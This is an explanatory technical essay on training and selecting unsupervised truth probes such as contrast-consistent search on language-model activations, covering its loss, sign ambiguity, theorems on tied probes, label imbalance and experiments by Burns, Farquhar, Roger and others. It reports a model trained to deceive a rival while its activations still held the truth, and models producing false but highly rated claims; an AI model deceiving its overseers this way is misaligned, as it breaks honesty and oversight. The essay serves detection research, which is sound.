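# Choosing Among Equally Consistent Truth Probes Without Labels

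## How a truth probe is trained without labels

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to judge whether a statement is true. Researchers build these probes because the text a model writes does not always reflect the information inside it. A model may repeat a common misconception, or write the answer its reader would like, while its activations still separate the true answer from the false one.

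Most probes are trained on examples that people have marked true or false. A smaller family is trained without labels and relies on logic, mainly the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known member of this family, contrast-consistent search (CCS). However, many different probes meet the same logical requirement, including some that track something other than truth, such as the opinion of a character in the text. Without labels, a person has no direct way to tell which probes track truth.

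### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. A linear probe multiplies each number in one such list by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into an answer. Geometrically, the list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, the weights define a direction in that space, and the probe measures how far along that direction the point lies. Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the model unchanged.

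Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, describe probing as a way to establish whether a model contains certain information, and point out that a linear probe assumes that a direction represents the feature of interest. This is a substantial assumption for truth. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the model must be able to evaluate the statement and must actually do so while processing the text, but they leave open exactly when both conditions hold.

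### Why avoid labels

Training a probe with trustworthy labels is routine, because logistic regression can find weights that separate the true examples from the false ones. But people may not know which examples are true. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, gave this problem its usual name in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which describes a model that predicts what a camera will show and internally represents the fact that somebody has tampered with the camera. People who look only at the predicted footage would mark the scene as fine, and a probe fitted to their labels could learn to do the same. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a present-day version of the problem, in which human feedback gets less reliable as models take on more complex work,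 and models that learn from it may copy human mistakes or produce false claims that people rate highly.

A subtler problem arises even when every label is correct. A correct label records what is true, and usually also what a well-informed person would say. If the two agree on every training example, we cannot tell from the data which one the probe measures.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) measures this confusion with a small game. The prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1), and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe fitted on those trials could be tracking either one. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation, then scored the ally-fitted probe on those trials. Its AUROC was 0.006.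 AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, which muddies the comparison somewhat, but a shortage of examples would more naturally push a probe toward 0.5 than toward 0.

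Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) argue in *CCS-Lib* that avoiding human labels is sometimes crucial for distinguishing a model's own knowledge from its representation of human beliefs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) severely criticize CCS in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, but they accept its motivation, which is that nobody has ground truth for what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. Training without labels removes one way for human error to reach the probe, but something else must then connect the probe to truth, and CCS uses consistency under negation.

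### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

CCS starts from a set of questions with two possible answers. For each question, the researcher writes a contrast pair, which is the same question answered both ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. Other answer pairs also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activations at the last token. The "Yes" text is written x⁺ and the "No" text x⁻, and their activations are φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

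**Normalising.** The two halves of a pair differ in truth, but they also differ in a much more obvious respect, namely that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that merely detected the final word would give perfectly opposite answers on every pair. To remove this difference, CCS computes the mean activation of all the "Yes" halves, μ⁺, and separately the mean of all the "No" halves, μ⁻, and subtracts each from its own group:

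φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, though they regard that as less essential. After the subtraction, the two groups no longer form separate clusters. The hope is that truth is now the main difference left within a pair. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies this as an implicit assumption of the method, since the next most salient feature may be something other than truth.

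The subtraction also depends on the mix of answers. If the right answer to every training question were "No", every "Yes" half would be false and every "No" half true, so subtracting the two means would remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. Canavan and colleagues tested unbalanced training sets using solutions to school-level maths problems. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS did significantly worse than when trained on a balanced set, as expected. When all were incorrect, it did about as well or better, which surprised them. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in each of their datasets, which itself requires labels.

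**Mapping to a probability.** The probe applies a linear map and then a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is the list of weights and b is the constant. The output is p⁺ on the "Yes" half and p⁻ on the "No" half. Each is meant to be the probability that the text in that half is true.

**Minimising the loss.** Training looks for the θ and b that make the following sum, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

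consistency term = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence term = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is zero when at least one of them is 0. Take a pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. Neither term is enough alone, as the extreme cases show:

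| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss needs both terms because a probe could minimise the consistency term alone by always outputting 0.5, and the confidence term alone by always outputting 0. Burns and colleagues run the minimisation from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss.

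The confidence term does more than rule out the 0.5 solution. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, using statements about which country a city is in. Full CCS reached 99% accuracy, while the consistency term alone reached 70%. When they blocked the 0.5 solution by other means, the consistency term alone still reached only 67%. They attribute the gap to the confidence term pulling the probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot.

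**Answering.** On a new question the two halves give two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and CCS averages them:

p̃ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

In the worked pair, this average is ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. An average above 0.5 counts as "Yes", provided that high outputs stand for truth.

### A simpler alternative: the top principal component

Burns and colleagues also tried a method without a consistency term. They computed the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) for every pair, found the top principal component of these differences, and split the questions into two groups by the sign of their differences along this component. The top principal component of a set of points is the direction along which the points have the largest variance, and each later component is the direction of largest variance at right angles to those before it. Computing them requires no labels and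 no random starting point. The method is called contrastive representation clustering with the top principal component (CRC-TPC), though many later papers call it "PCA".

The reasoning is that the halves of a pair are nearly identical apart from their truth, so truth should dominate the differences. A standard identity, which Schouten and Bloem take over from earlier work by Nora Belrose and others, makes clearer what the method favours. If A and B are the positions of the two halves along some direction, then

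Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

A direction therefore scores well if the activations spread widely along it, and also if the two halves move in opposite ways. The covariance part is a rough proxy for negation consistency, but the variance parts have no connection with truth and can outweigh it. On the same city statements, CRC-TPC reached 99% accuracy when Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the answer token, but only 51%, no better than guessing, when they read them one token later, at the full stop. The second principal component at the full stop reached 97%.

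### Sign ambiguity

Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant changes each output p to 1 − p, so the reversed probe answers "No" wherever the original answered "Yes". The two probes are equally consistent, because the sum of 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ differs from 1 by the same amount as the sum of p⁺ and p⁻. If the original assigns high values to true statements, the reversed probe assigns them to false ones, and the consistency requirement gives no basis for choosing between them. CRC-TPC has the same problem, since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

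The two mirror images do not always have the same loss under the original CCS loss. The mirror image of the worked pair has p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.8, which gives a confidence term of 0.01 and a loss of 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the original pair. Farquhar and colleagues trace this difference, which has nothing to do with truth, to the confidence term, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Among probes that output the same constant for every text, the original loss is lowest at 0.4, though there is no good reason to prefer that value. They replace the confidence term with the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Under this symmetric version, every probe has exactly the same loss as its mirror image, which is 0.02 for the worked pair.

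Researchers usually use test labels to choose a probe's sign when they publish its accuracy. Burns and colleagues compute the accuracy with both signs and report the higher one, a step Farquhar and colleagues call "truth-disambiguation". Canavan and colleagues choose the direction with the higher AUROC. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explicitly describes the general practice as unsupervised training followed by evaluation with ground-truth labels.

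This help is only a single binary choice per probe, but it means that a reported accuracy can never fall below 50%, and that pure guessing would average about 52% on a test set of 400 questions. More importantly, a user with no labels would not know which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues sketch a way to settle this without labels, using conjunctions, but they did not use it for their reported figures. Laurito and colleagues settle it with Platt scaling, which fits a scale and an offset to a classifier's scores and ordinarily needs labels.

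### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models (T5, UnifiedQA, T0, GPT-J, RoBERTa and DeBERTa), all far less capable than today's, and on ten datasets ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. Most datasets supplied 1,000 questions, 60% for training and 40% for testing, in about nine different prompt wordings. They mainly compared CCS with calibrated zero-shot prompting, which puts the question to the model directly, compares the probabilities it assigns to the two answers, and shifts the threshold so that the predictions split evenly.

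| Method | Uses truth labels in training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot prompting | No | 67.2% |
| CRC-TPC | No | 70.1% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Supervised probe (logistic regression) | Yes | 83.7% |

These averages cover five models. Burns and colleagues excluded T0 because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. The four-point average advantage over prompting varied by model. On T5, CCS scored 71.5% and prompting scored 58.8%, but on RoBERTa CCS did slightly worse than prompting.

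A result with UnifiedQA did the most for the method's reputation. When Burns and colleagues put a series of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question, the accuracy of prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to identify the truth even when the prefix misled the model's output. But they caution that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect on the model, so the wrong answers may have lowered accuracy only because the prefix was strange.

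The 12.5-point gap between CCS and the supervised probe seems at least as informative as the gain over prompting, because the activations held a good deal of information about the right answers that CCS did not find. In Schouten and Bloem's later tests on Llama-2-7b, average CCS accuracy at the answer token varied widely with the dataset, from 99% or 100% on simple factual statements to 54% on RTE, which tests whether one sentence implies another.

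### Selecting and rejecting

All these accuracies come from datasets with known answers, but the approach is meant for cases where no answers are known. A user will then have several candidate probes, from different starting points, prompts, layers or methods, and no accuracies to compare. Canavan and colleagues warn that in this setting an inadequate method may fail silently until the failure is catastrophic. The user needs a criterion that works without labels, such as low loss or stable answers.

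A user can apply a criterion of this kind either to select the candidate that scores best, or to reject the candidates that score badly and draw no conclusion about the rest. The corresponding errors are false selection, where the criterion passes a probe that does not track truth, and false rejection, where it discards one that does.

Selecting a probe by a criterion requires evidence that probes for other features seldom score well on it, while rejecting a probe requires evidence that truth probes seldom score badly. Negation consistency gives reasonable grounds for rejecting a probe, because truth obeys it, up to noise in the model's representation. It gives much weaker grounds for selecting one, since the opinions of a fictional character can obey it too.

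Choosing the component with the most variance can select a poor probe and reject a good one. In Schouten and Bloem's city data, a user who applied this rule to activations at the full-stop token would have adopted a probe with 51% accuracy and discarded one with 97%. Without labels, the procedure would not have revealed either mistake.

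## How many probes satisfy the same objective

Burns and colleagues designed CCS on the premise that truth satisfies consistency rules that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. If that is right, a probe with a low loss is probably a truth probe, or at worst one of a few candidates. Farquhar and colleagues challenged this premise with two theorems, both of which have short proofs.

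### Two theorems about the loss

Take any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. The rule might be whether the correct answer is "Yes", or whether the question contains an even number of letters. Now define a probe that outputs h on the "Yes" half of each pair and the opposite on the "No" half:

p⁺ = h  and  p⁻ = 1 − h

The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. Since h is 0 or 1, either h or 1 − h is 0, so the confidence term is also 0. The loss cannot be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's answer to the question is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h. This result is the first theorem, and it means that a probe that reports whether the number of letters is even has zero loss, just like a probe that reports the truth.

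A trained probe never quite reaches that ideal, because its outputs pass through a sigmoid and stay strictly between 0 and 1. The second theorem covers such probes. It shows that, under the symmetric version of the loss, for any probe and any labelling g of the questions, there is another probe that has the same loss and gives exactly the labelling g.

The proof works by flipping individual pairs, which means replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The mirror-image probe does this to every pair at once. Flipping a pair changes the answer but not the symmetric loss, because p⁺ + p⁻ still differs from 1 by the same amount and the four numbers in the confidence term only change places. For the worked pair with outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the average goes from 0.85 to 0.15, so "Yes" becomes "No".

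Flipping a pair thus reverses one answer without changing the symmetric loss. Flipping exactly the pairs on which the original probe disagrees with g produces the labelling g. (A pair whose average is exactly 0.5 has no answer to reverse. The published proof omits this case, which hardly matters in practice.) For 600 questions there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible labellings, a number with 181 digits, and all of them can be reached with the same loss.

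Farquhar and colleagues prove that these probes exist as mathematical functions. They acknowledge that their theorems don't show that a linear probe can express these functions or that training would find them.

A linear probe may be unable to express even a simple rule based on whether a question has an even or odd number of letters. The letter count is the same for both halves of a pair, but the probe has to give them opposite outputs. It must therefore combine the letter count with the final word, giving a high output for "even and Yes" or "odd and No" and a low one otherwise. A linear probe can't compute this combination from one direction for the letter count and another for the final word. It can succeed only if the model already represents the combination along some direction, or if the training set is small enough to memorise.

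Truth has the same form, since a text ending in "No" is true exactly when the answer is "No". But true text tends to be followed by more true text, so a language model has an obvious use for the truth of a completed text but not for the letter-count combination. The theorems therefore show that a low loss alone is no evidence of truth, but they don't refute Burns's empirical premise about which features a model represents. The case against that premise rests on experiments, including those in which Farquhar and colleagues inserted irrelevant words or a character's opinion and found probes that tracked the insertion.

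### What a linear probe can memorise

Memorisation is easy to analyse exactly. The derivation below does not come from Farquhar and colleagues or from any other cited paper.

Suppose there are n training pairs, all with the same prompt wording, and each text gives d activations. The input to the sigmoid is the logit, z = θ · φ̃(x) + b. A positive logit gives an output above 0.5.

1. Centring makes the activations of all the "Yes" halves sum to zero, and likewise those of the "No" halves. The mean logit on each half is therefore b, whatever the weights are.
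2. The 2n centred activation vectors thus obey two linear relations, one for each half. Assume they obey no others, which requires d to be at least 2n − 2. Then for any list of target logits that sums to zero on each half, some θ hits every target exactly, with b = 0.
3. Take any balanced labelling, meaning one that answers "Yes" to half of the questions. For each "Yes" question, set the targets to +c and −c on the two halves, and for each "No" question to −c and +c. Because the labelling is balanced, the targets on each half sum to zero, so a suitable θ exists.
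4. The two outputs on every pair add up to exactly 1, so the consistency term is zero. The confidence term is σ(−c)², which is about 0.00004 for c = 5 and shrinks towards zero as the weights grow.

Any balanced labelling of the training questions, even a random one, can have a training loss arbitrarily close to zero. A set of 600 questions has about 2⁵⁹⁵ balanced labellings, or 2⁵⁹⁴ if a labelling and its mirror image count as one.

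The condition on d is realistic. For most datasets, Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions, which requires 1,198 dimensions. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), which describes follow-up experiments on CCS, Fabien Roger reports 4,096 activations for GPT-J and 1,024 for UnifiedQA. GPT-J easily meets the condition, and UnifiedQA falls slightly short. Both meet it on COPA, a smaller dataset of cause-and-effect questions with 300 training pairs. The threshold is also somewhat conservative, because the logits only need to be large and have the right sign for the loss to be low. They don't need to be equal.

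Schouten and Bloem analyse the same problem using the sum of the two activation vectors in each pair. A direction is perfectly consistent if all these sums have a zero component along it. The sums from 600 centred pairs span at most 599 dimensions, which in GPT-J leaves at least 3,497 dimensions of perfectly consistent directions. Along many of these directions the training activations don't vary, so the probe outputs 0.5 for every training input, and the confidence term rules them out. For any balanced labelling, there is still a direction among the rest that fits it.

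Training on several prompt wordings at once removes most of this freedom. With the nine or so wordings of the original study, each normalised separately, the 1,198 conditions become 10,782. This is far more than GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, so a probe can no longer fit an arbitrary labelling exactly and has to use a feature that recurs across wordings. This protects against random labellings but does little against a feature such as popular opinion, which recurs across wordings just as truth does. Farquhar and colleagues used one wording in their main experiments and found no major effect on accuracy when they compared this with using several, so pure memorisation is probably not the main reason CCS goes wrong in practice.

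A memorised labelling can be a problem even though it would fail on new questions. Burns regards CCS mainly as a way to cluster examples, and in a comment on Roger's post he points out that the questions one wants answered can always go into the training set. In that use there are no new questions, and the user would receive the memorised labelling as the result.

Training may not find such a labelling. It starts from small weights and runs for a limited number of steps, so it favours labellings that small weights can express. These lie along directions where the activations vary a lot, while an arbitrary labelling usually needs large weights on directions with little variation. Training therefore selects among the tied candidates largely by how much the activations vary along their directions, which has no necessary connection with truth.

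### When the true answers are unbalanced

The derivation covers only balanced labellings, and the true answers may not be balanced. If the answer to every training question is "Yes", a correct probe must assign a higher logit to the "Yes" half of every pair. Centring makes the mean logit the same on both halves, so no linear probe can produce this labelling on its own training set.

Partial imbalance makes the truth harder to fit, but not impossible. If 90 of 100 answers are "Yes" and the probe gives each of them a logit of 3 (a probability of about 0.95), the logits on the other ten "Yes" halves must average −27 for the total to be zero. A balanced labelling doesn't require such extreme logits and can reach a low loss with smaller weights.

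A simplified model shows how much prominence truth loses. Suppose that along some direction every true text sits at +1 and every false text at −1. Centring then shifts the texts by an amount that depends on the mix of answers:

| Share of the more common answer | Distance from the boundary, common answer | Distance from the boundary, rare answer | Variance along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
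| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.04 |

Without noise, the direction still sorts every pair correctly. But questions with the common answer end up close to the boundary, where a little noise reverses them, and the direction accounts for less and less of the variance that training searches for.

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a forum post that began as an attempt to replicate the original paper, identifies the same mechanism and tests it. It reuses models and datasets from the original study, discarding examples with one of the two answers to reach a chosen imbalance. On IMDB film reviews, performance fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, the decline was milder and became considerable at 10/90. The post reports surprise at how well CCS held up on some datasets,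 but the simplified model makes this less surprising, since truth keeps almost two thirds of its variance at 20/80.

Many practical uses involve far more extreme splits. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on sequences of safe and malicious computer commands, using training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. At 99% and 100%, the only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 on the test set was a probe trained with labels on an easy, unrelated task, comparing numbers, so the mix of safe and malicious commands could not affect its training. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on Llama 3.1 8B, where CCS could reach 0.75 with a balanced training set.

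The simplified model does not explain why only the all-correct training set hurt CCS in their tests on school-level maths. In the model, the all-correct and all-incorrect sets are mirror images and should do equal damage. One possible explanation is that real texts vary more than the model's two points allow. If some wrong solutions look more obviously wrong than others, that variation survives centring and may reveal the truth direction even without any correct examples. Nobody seems to have tested this guess.

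If true and false statements are unbalanced in the training set, a user may wrongly reject the probe that tracks truth, because its loss may be higher than that of a probe tracking a balanced but irrelevant feature. A user without labels cannot check the balance directly. Canavan and colleagues suggest estimating rough labels with a weak classifier, such as direct prompting, and using them to resample the training set so that it is more balanced, but they warn that prominent irrelevant features could also mislead the weak classifier.

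### Twenty orthogonal probes

Roger investigated how many directions work in practice. The method, which Roger calls recursive CCS and credits to an idea of Nora Belrose's, starts with an ordinary CCS probe and then trains more probes one at a time, each with a direction orthogonal to those of all earlier probes. Roger trained 20 probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, with ten random seeds, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy.

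On UnifiedQA, with all datasets pooled, accuracy fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. Average accuracy declined only slightly over all 20 probes, though somewhat more on GPT-J. Roger concluded that at least 20 directions are good candidates for the one that represents the model's beliefs, and that ordinary CCS finds just one of these candidates.

In a second experiment, Roger tested untrained probes with random weights, and on some easy datasets their accuracy averaged about 75%. Using test labels to choose each probe's better sign explains only one or two percentage points of the excess over 50%. In his comment on the post, Burns agreed that future work should use random probes as a baseline, but doubted that they would do as well on most models and datasets. He also noted that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors by a factor of five. Both Farquhar and colleagues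 and Canavan and colleagues later included random probes in their comparisons.

On these datasets, this baseline is better evidence that one labelling dominates than that there are many truth probes. A random direction can track the right answers only if the differences between the two halves of each pair lie largely along a single axis, the one that separates right from wrong. In a simple model where each difference consists of a truth component plus noise spread evenly over many dimensions, random probes average 75% accuracy when truth accounts for half of the total variance.

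Roger's third experiment removed a single direction from the data. Roger used labels to compute the mean activation of the true texts minus that of the false texts, then projected the data so that nothing varied along this direction. CCS and supervised probes both fell to about 50% accuracy. Roger concluded that one direction contains all the linearly available information about truth and that CCS fails to find it. Burns took the result as a sign that there is functionally only one truth-like feature.

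The result is weaker evidence than either reading suggests, because much the same thing would happen with almost any labelling. Removing the difference between the means of two groups makes the means equal, so no linear score can then differ between the groups on average. Alex Mennen made a more general version of this argument in the discussion of the post. Roger replied, correctly, that the drop to chance is not automatic, since outliers can shift a mean and leave a usable classifier. But this only makes the result informative about the shape of the data, not about how many truth-like features there are.

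### Different directions and different labellings

In the same discussion, Roger gives an example in which 20 orthogonal probes all label the texts identically. Suppose every true text is at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text is at (−1, −1, …, −1) in a 20-dimensional space. Each coordinate then classifies the texts perfectly, and the 20 corresponding directions are orthogonal. Removing one coordinate leaves the other 19 intact, so accuracy does not fall. Removing the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which is the difference between the means, moves every text to the same point, so no probe can separate true from false. This reproduces the main pattern of Roger's results.

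Orthogonal directions can carry the same information, although Roger's post describes the 20 probes as using "completely different information". Burns's main objection was similar. He cared about how many of the directions are functionally equivalent, and his best guess was that many planes can separate two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space.

Principal components provide a stricter test because their directions are orthogonal and their scores on the data are also uncorrelated. Schouten and Bloem measured the accuracy of the first five components of the pair differences in Llama-2-7b. At the answer token, the first component reached 94% on Amazon product reviews, while the next four reached only 47% to 54%. On IMDB, the first reached 87% and the others 51% to 58%. We would expect this if many accurate directions reflected a single labelling, though Roger used other models.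 The pattern did not hold on SNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where the first and third components both reached 77%. Since their scores are uncorrelated, they probably give noticeably different labellings.

The direct way to find out is to compare answers. Let m be the share of questions on which two probes disagree. Because the sign of each probe is arbitrary, the useful measure is

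D = the smaller of m and 1 − m

D is 0 for functionally equivalent probes, including mirror images, and can't exceed 0.5. For two independent random labellings of 400 questions, D would average about 0.48. A user can compute D for every pair of candidates without labels, group the candidates whose D is below a few percent, and count the groups instead of the directions.

The accuracies of two probes only limit how often they can disagree. If two probes score 92% and 91% on the same questions, they disagree on between 1% and 17% of them, or 4 to 68 questions in a test set of 400. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 16%. Roger reported accuracies but no pairwise disagreements, and Burns replied that he still wanted to know whether the predictions differed meaningfully.

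The upper limit also applies only to questions like those in the test set. Two probes that are both accurate on questions with known answers must agree on most of them, but they may disagree more often on questions whose answers nobody knows, which are the ones people want truth probes for. D is therefore most useful when the user measures it on the target questions.

### How many truth-like features there are

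The dispute about the number of candidates is usually put in terms of bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question that halves the list, so choosing among N equally plausible candidates takes log₂ N bits. The participants count different things, however:

| Source of the estimate | What it counts | Candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns | Truth-like features that a model consistently represents | 2 to 8, perhaps 1,024 | 1 to 3, perhaps 10 |
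| Roger | Combinations of 20 orthogonal directions | At least about a million | At least 20 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Beliefs of simulated people and groups | Many, no figure given | No figure given |
| The derivation above | Balanced labellings of 600 training questions | About 2⁵⁹⁴ | 594 |

The last row describes what the loss allows when memorisation is possible. Burns's December 2022 argument is about what a model represents. It concerns language models much more capable than those of the time, and it has three premises.

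Burns first assumes that the model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features, because few are useful on ordinary text. It is useful to represent whether a statement is true or whether a human would believe it, but seldom whether Bill Gates in particular would, unless the prompt asks. Burns also assumes that researchers can list all of these features, for example by finding one and then searching for others that have a low loss but are decorrelated from it. His third assumption is that the list includes the model's own view. If all three hold, researchers need only a few more bits of information to identify that view, and Burns hoped to get them from further tests that need no labels. He thought that even needing ten bits would not make the problem very different.

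Roger's objection applies to the listing, because Recursive CCS, which resembles the search that Burns proposed, was still finding accurate probes after 20 rounds. Roger adds that combinations of these directions are often good candidates too. If each of the 20 directions can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, so choosing one takes "at least 20 bits". The evidence about combinations is thin, because it comes from earlier experiments that the post does not include.

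Burns proposed a search for decorrelated features, while recursive CCS only requires orthogonal directions. In the example with 20 coordinates, the directions are orthogonal but their outputs are perfectly correlated, so all of the million or so combinations (except the empty one) give the same labelling. A user with that dataset would need only one bit, to fix the sign. Roger's result therefore shows that many directions satisfy the objective, but it does not contradict Burns's estimate of how many different features there are. Repeating the experiment with a penalty on correlated outputs would be a fairer test of Burns's premise.

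Farquhar and colleagues reject the claim that few features satisfy the objective. Models learn to predict internet text, and it helps them to represent superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Such beliefs are about as consistent under negation as the truth is. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same difficulty with more elaborate consistency rules, since a simulated person's beliefs would tend to obey those too.

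This seems plausible, but it threatens Burns's estimate less than one might think, because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A model that represented a thousand believers would leave about ten bits, which Burns had already allowed for, and one that represented a million would leave about 20.

The count grows much faster if a probe can follow different believers on different subjects. With 30 subjects and two believers per subject, there are 2³⁰ possible labellings, so 30 bits remain to be settled. One experiment by Farquhar and colleagues suggests this can happen. It produced probes that were right about most topics but repeated a character's wrong answers about companies. To my knowledge, no one has tested whether such mixtures are common in models that have not been given an opinionated character.

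The same reservation applies to Farquhar and colleagues' other experiments with opinions. They put the character into the prompt, and Burns had already conceded that a prompt can make a model represent a particular person's view. They also acknowledge that their probes may not have tracked the character's opinion itself. In the film-review experiment, a probe that checked whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the opinion matched the one in the final answer would have given the same results. The experiments therefore show that CCS can select something other than truth, but they are only indirect evidence that models simulate many believers in ordinary use.

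Neither side has tested the premise that one of the candidate probes tracks the model's own view. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 might represent little more than what a human would say is true, and expected a separate representation of the model's own view to appear only in more capable models. If a model has no such representation, or has one that a linear probe cannot read, then every candidate tracks something else and extra bits of information will not help.

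## The loss value and the pull of prominent features

The oldest criterion for choosing a probe is the loss itself. Burns and colleagues used it to choose which of their ten training runs to keep. They also used it for models with two parts, an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the answer. They chose the part whose activations generally gave the lower loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false model output, still keeps the lowest-loss CCS run and uses labels only to fix the sign.

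Any labelling can in principle reach the same loss, so choosing the probe with the lowest loss works only if training happens to give truth probes lower losses than other probes.

### The loss of a constant answer

A loss value needs a reference point. The natural one is a probe that ignores the text and outputs the same number p on both halves of every pair. Its consistency term is [p − (1 − p)]² = (2p − 1)² and its confidence term is p², so

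L(p) = p² + (2p − 1)² = 5p² − 4p + 1

The derivative, 10p − 4, is zero at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. The footnote in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* gives this baseline with 2p² in place of 2p inside the bracket. That formula would have a minimum of about 0.44 at p ≈ 0.61, but the footnote's values of 0.4 and 0.2 are correct. Under the symmetric loss, constant outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 both score 0.2.

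A linear probe gives this constant answer when all its weights are zero and b is about −0.41. Training that finds the lowest available loss therefore never ends above 0.2 on its own training pairs. The loss on new pairs can be higher, and Roger found that it sometimes exceeded 0.2 on test pairs. In those cases, the constant answer, which ignores the activations, would have had a lower loss than the trained probe.

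Roger traced this to overfitting. On test pairs, the probes often gave both halves a high probability or both a low one, with great confidence. The original paper illustrated CCS with a histogram of well-separated outputs, but Burns confirmed that the histogram showed training data. When Roger repeated the plot on test data, many averaged outputs clustered around 0.5, the value that contradictory pairs produce.

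Yet the same probes were still accurate. A few made-up pairs show how this can happen. Suppose that the right answer to each question is "Yes":

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Averaged output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.545 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | No |

The only wrong answer has the lowest loss by far, and the pair with the dreadful loss of 1.60 gets the right answer. The averaged output exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Because the sigmoid always increases, this happens exactly when

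θ · [φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)] > 0

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* uses this rearrangement to show that the answers depend only on the differences between the halves. The loss also depends on the constant b and the length of θ, which don't affect the answers, so two probes can give identical answers to every question and have very different losses.

In the discussion of Roger's post, Burns replied that accuracy matters quite a bit more than loss. This is a fair defence of the method, since users care more about correct answers than a low loss. But it doesn't help anyone choose a probe without labels, because they can measure the loss but not the accuracy.

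Loss and accuracy sometimes move together. Roger trained the probes with a mild penalty on large weights, and removing it made the test loss much worse and accuracy somewhat lower. Users should also compute the loss on fresh pairs, which requires no labels, because a probe that has memorised its training pairs will have a low training loss whatever feature it tracks.

### Choosing between runs and between layers

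When every run finds much the same labelling, the choice among them hardly matters. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random seeds on each of nine datasets. At the answer token, accuracy barely varied on simple factual statements or film reviews, but on SNLI it averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so a good rule for choosing among runs would help a lot there.

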